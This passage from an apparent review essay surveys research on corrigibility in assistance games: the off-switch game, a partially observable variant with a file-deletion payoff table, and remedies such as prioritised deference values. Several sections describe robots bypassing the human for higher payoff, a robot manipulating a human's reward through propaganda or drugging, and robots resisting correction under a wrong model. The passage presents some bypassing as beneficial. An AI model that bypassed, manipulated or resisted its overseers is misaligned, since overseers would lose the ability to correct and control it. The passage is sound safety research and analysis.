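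Yudkowsky answers that the robot will stop learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be disastrously wrong under any learning rule people currently know how to write. If the rule is wrong, the robot also has no reason to let the human rewrite it.

The disagreement is largely about whether R can end up with a wrong model that H cannot correct. This can happen if R's behaviour model is wrong, even when its prior over rewards is wide. A robot that reads win-shift-lose-stay signals backwards becomes more certain of the wrong arm the longer it watches. Russell's first point therefore holds only if R also has a wide prior over behaviour models. However, Yudkowsky does not prove that every available rule ends in disaster, and experiments by Hong and colleagues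 suggest that in small, well-understood tasks a small error in the behaviour model usually causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch theorem also assumes that H knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a rational H and a correct model.

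In their example, H wants to delete some files. H knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and R knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If R always waits, H should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives the team an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if R runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, with H still allowing it only on version 2.0. H can then infer from R's waiting that the code is modern, but only because R bypasses H half the time.

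The robot can always defer if the human knows everything the robot knows, and never needs to if the robot knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In one example with three versions of an operating system, the robot always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the robot does best by running one type of code without asking.

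Enough communication solves the problem. If R could tell H which type of code it had, H could make every decision and the average payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, adding just one message to those R can send changes its best strategy in some games from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These robots bypass H for H's benefit, and they are right to. But a robot with a wrong model might also bypass H because it believes that doing so benefits H. H cannot tell the two cases apart without the information that R has.

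R may also be able to influence H's judgement. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, R can change which reward H pursues, for example through propaganda or drugging. R can then choose the reward that is easier to maximise and treat H's later behaviour as evidence that H wanted that reward all along. R could therefore ask for permission every time and always receive it.

### Making the robot easier to correct

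One proposed remedy is to make R uncertain about the behaviour model as well as the reward. In the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author favours this over trying to perfect a single model, since no model of people will ever be free of error.

Whether this makes R more willing to defer depends on what R is uncertain about. In one round of the off-switch game, only R's average estimate of e matters. If R thinks e is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, it acts as if e were 0.25 and waits. In the earlier coffee example, R could never rule out a 10% chance that H prefers tea and always picks the worse drink. R expects H to approve of coffee either way, so it gains nothing by asking. R has a reason to defer only if H's answer could settle some of its uncertainty.

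Another approach is to choose strategies that let H redirect R. The pragmatic robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac does this in the block-building game, where a literal robot can leave H with no way to get the shape they want. But H can steer the pragmatic robot only towards goals already in its model, so someone who wanted a third shape could not ask for it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that R would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if H did something very unlikely under every goal in its model, which is a partial safeguard. Like the test for missing features, this safeguard is weak when a wrong model happens to fit H's behaviour.

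*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. The robot must be able to work out the human's values from what it observes, know everything the human has observed, and control its own shutdown. The human must never request shutdown unnecessarily. A robot with a wrong model of the human's behaviour may well be unable to work out the human's values, and so fail the first condition.

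Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal separate from the task. R has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to H, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. No amount of task reward can outweigh a higher goal. Nayebi proves that such a robot is corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the analysis to several rounds. A sign error in the task reward, like the one in Carey's example, should therefore not be enough to make R resist shutdown, although an error in the deference goal still could.

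This safety lowers the payoff in the file-deletion game, where a robot that always waits and cannot tell H about the code earns 1 instead of 1.75. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, so a robot can obey every correction and still do more harm than good. Obeying every shutdown request is not always desirable either, as the example of the toddler in the car shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them. An engineer who follows this approach has to specify when R should obey, and R has to recognise those circumstances correctly, including whether the person pressing the switch is a toddler.
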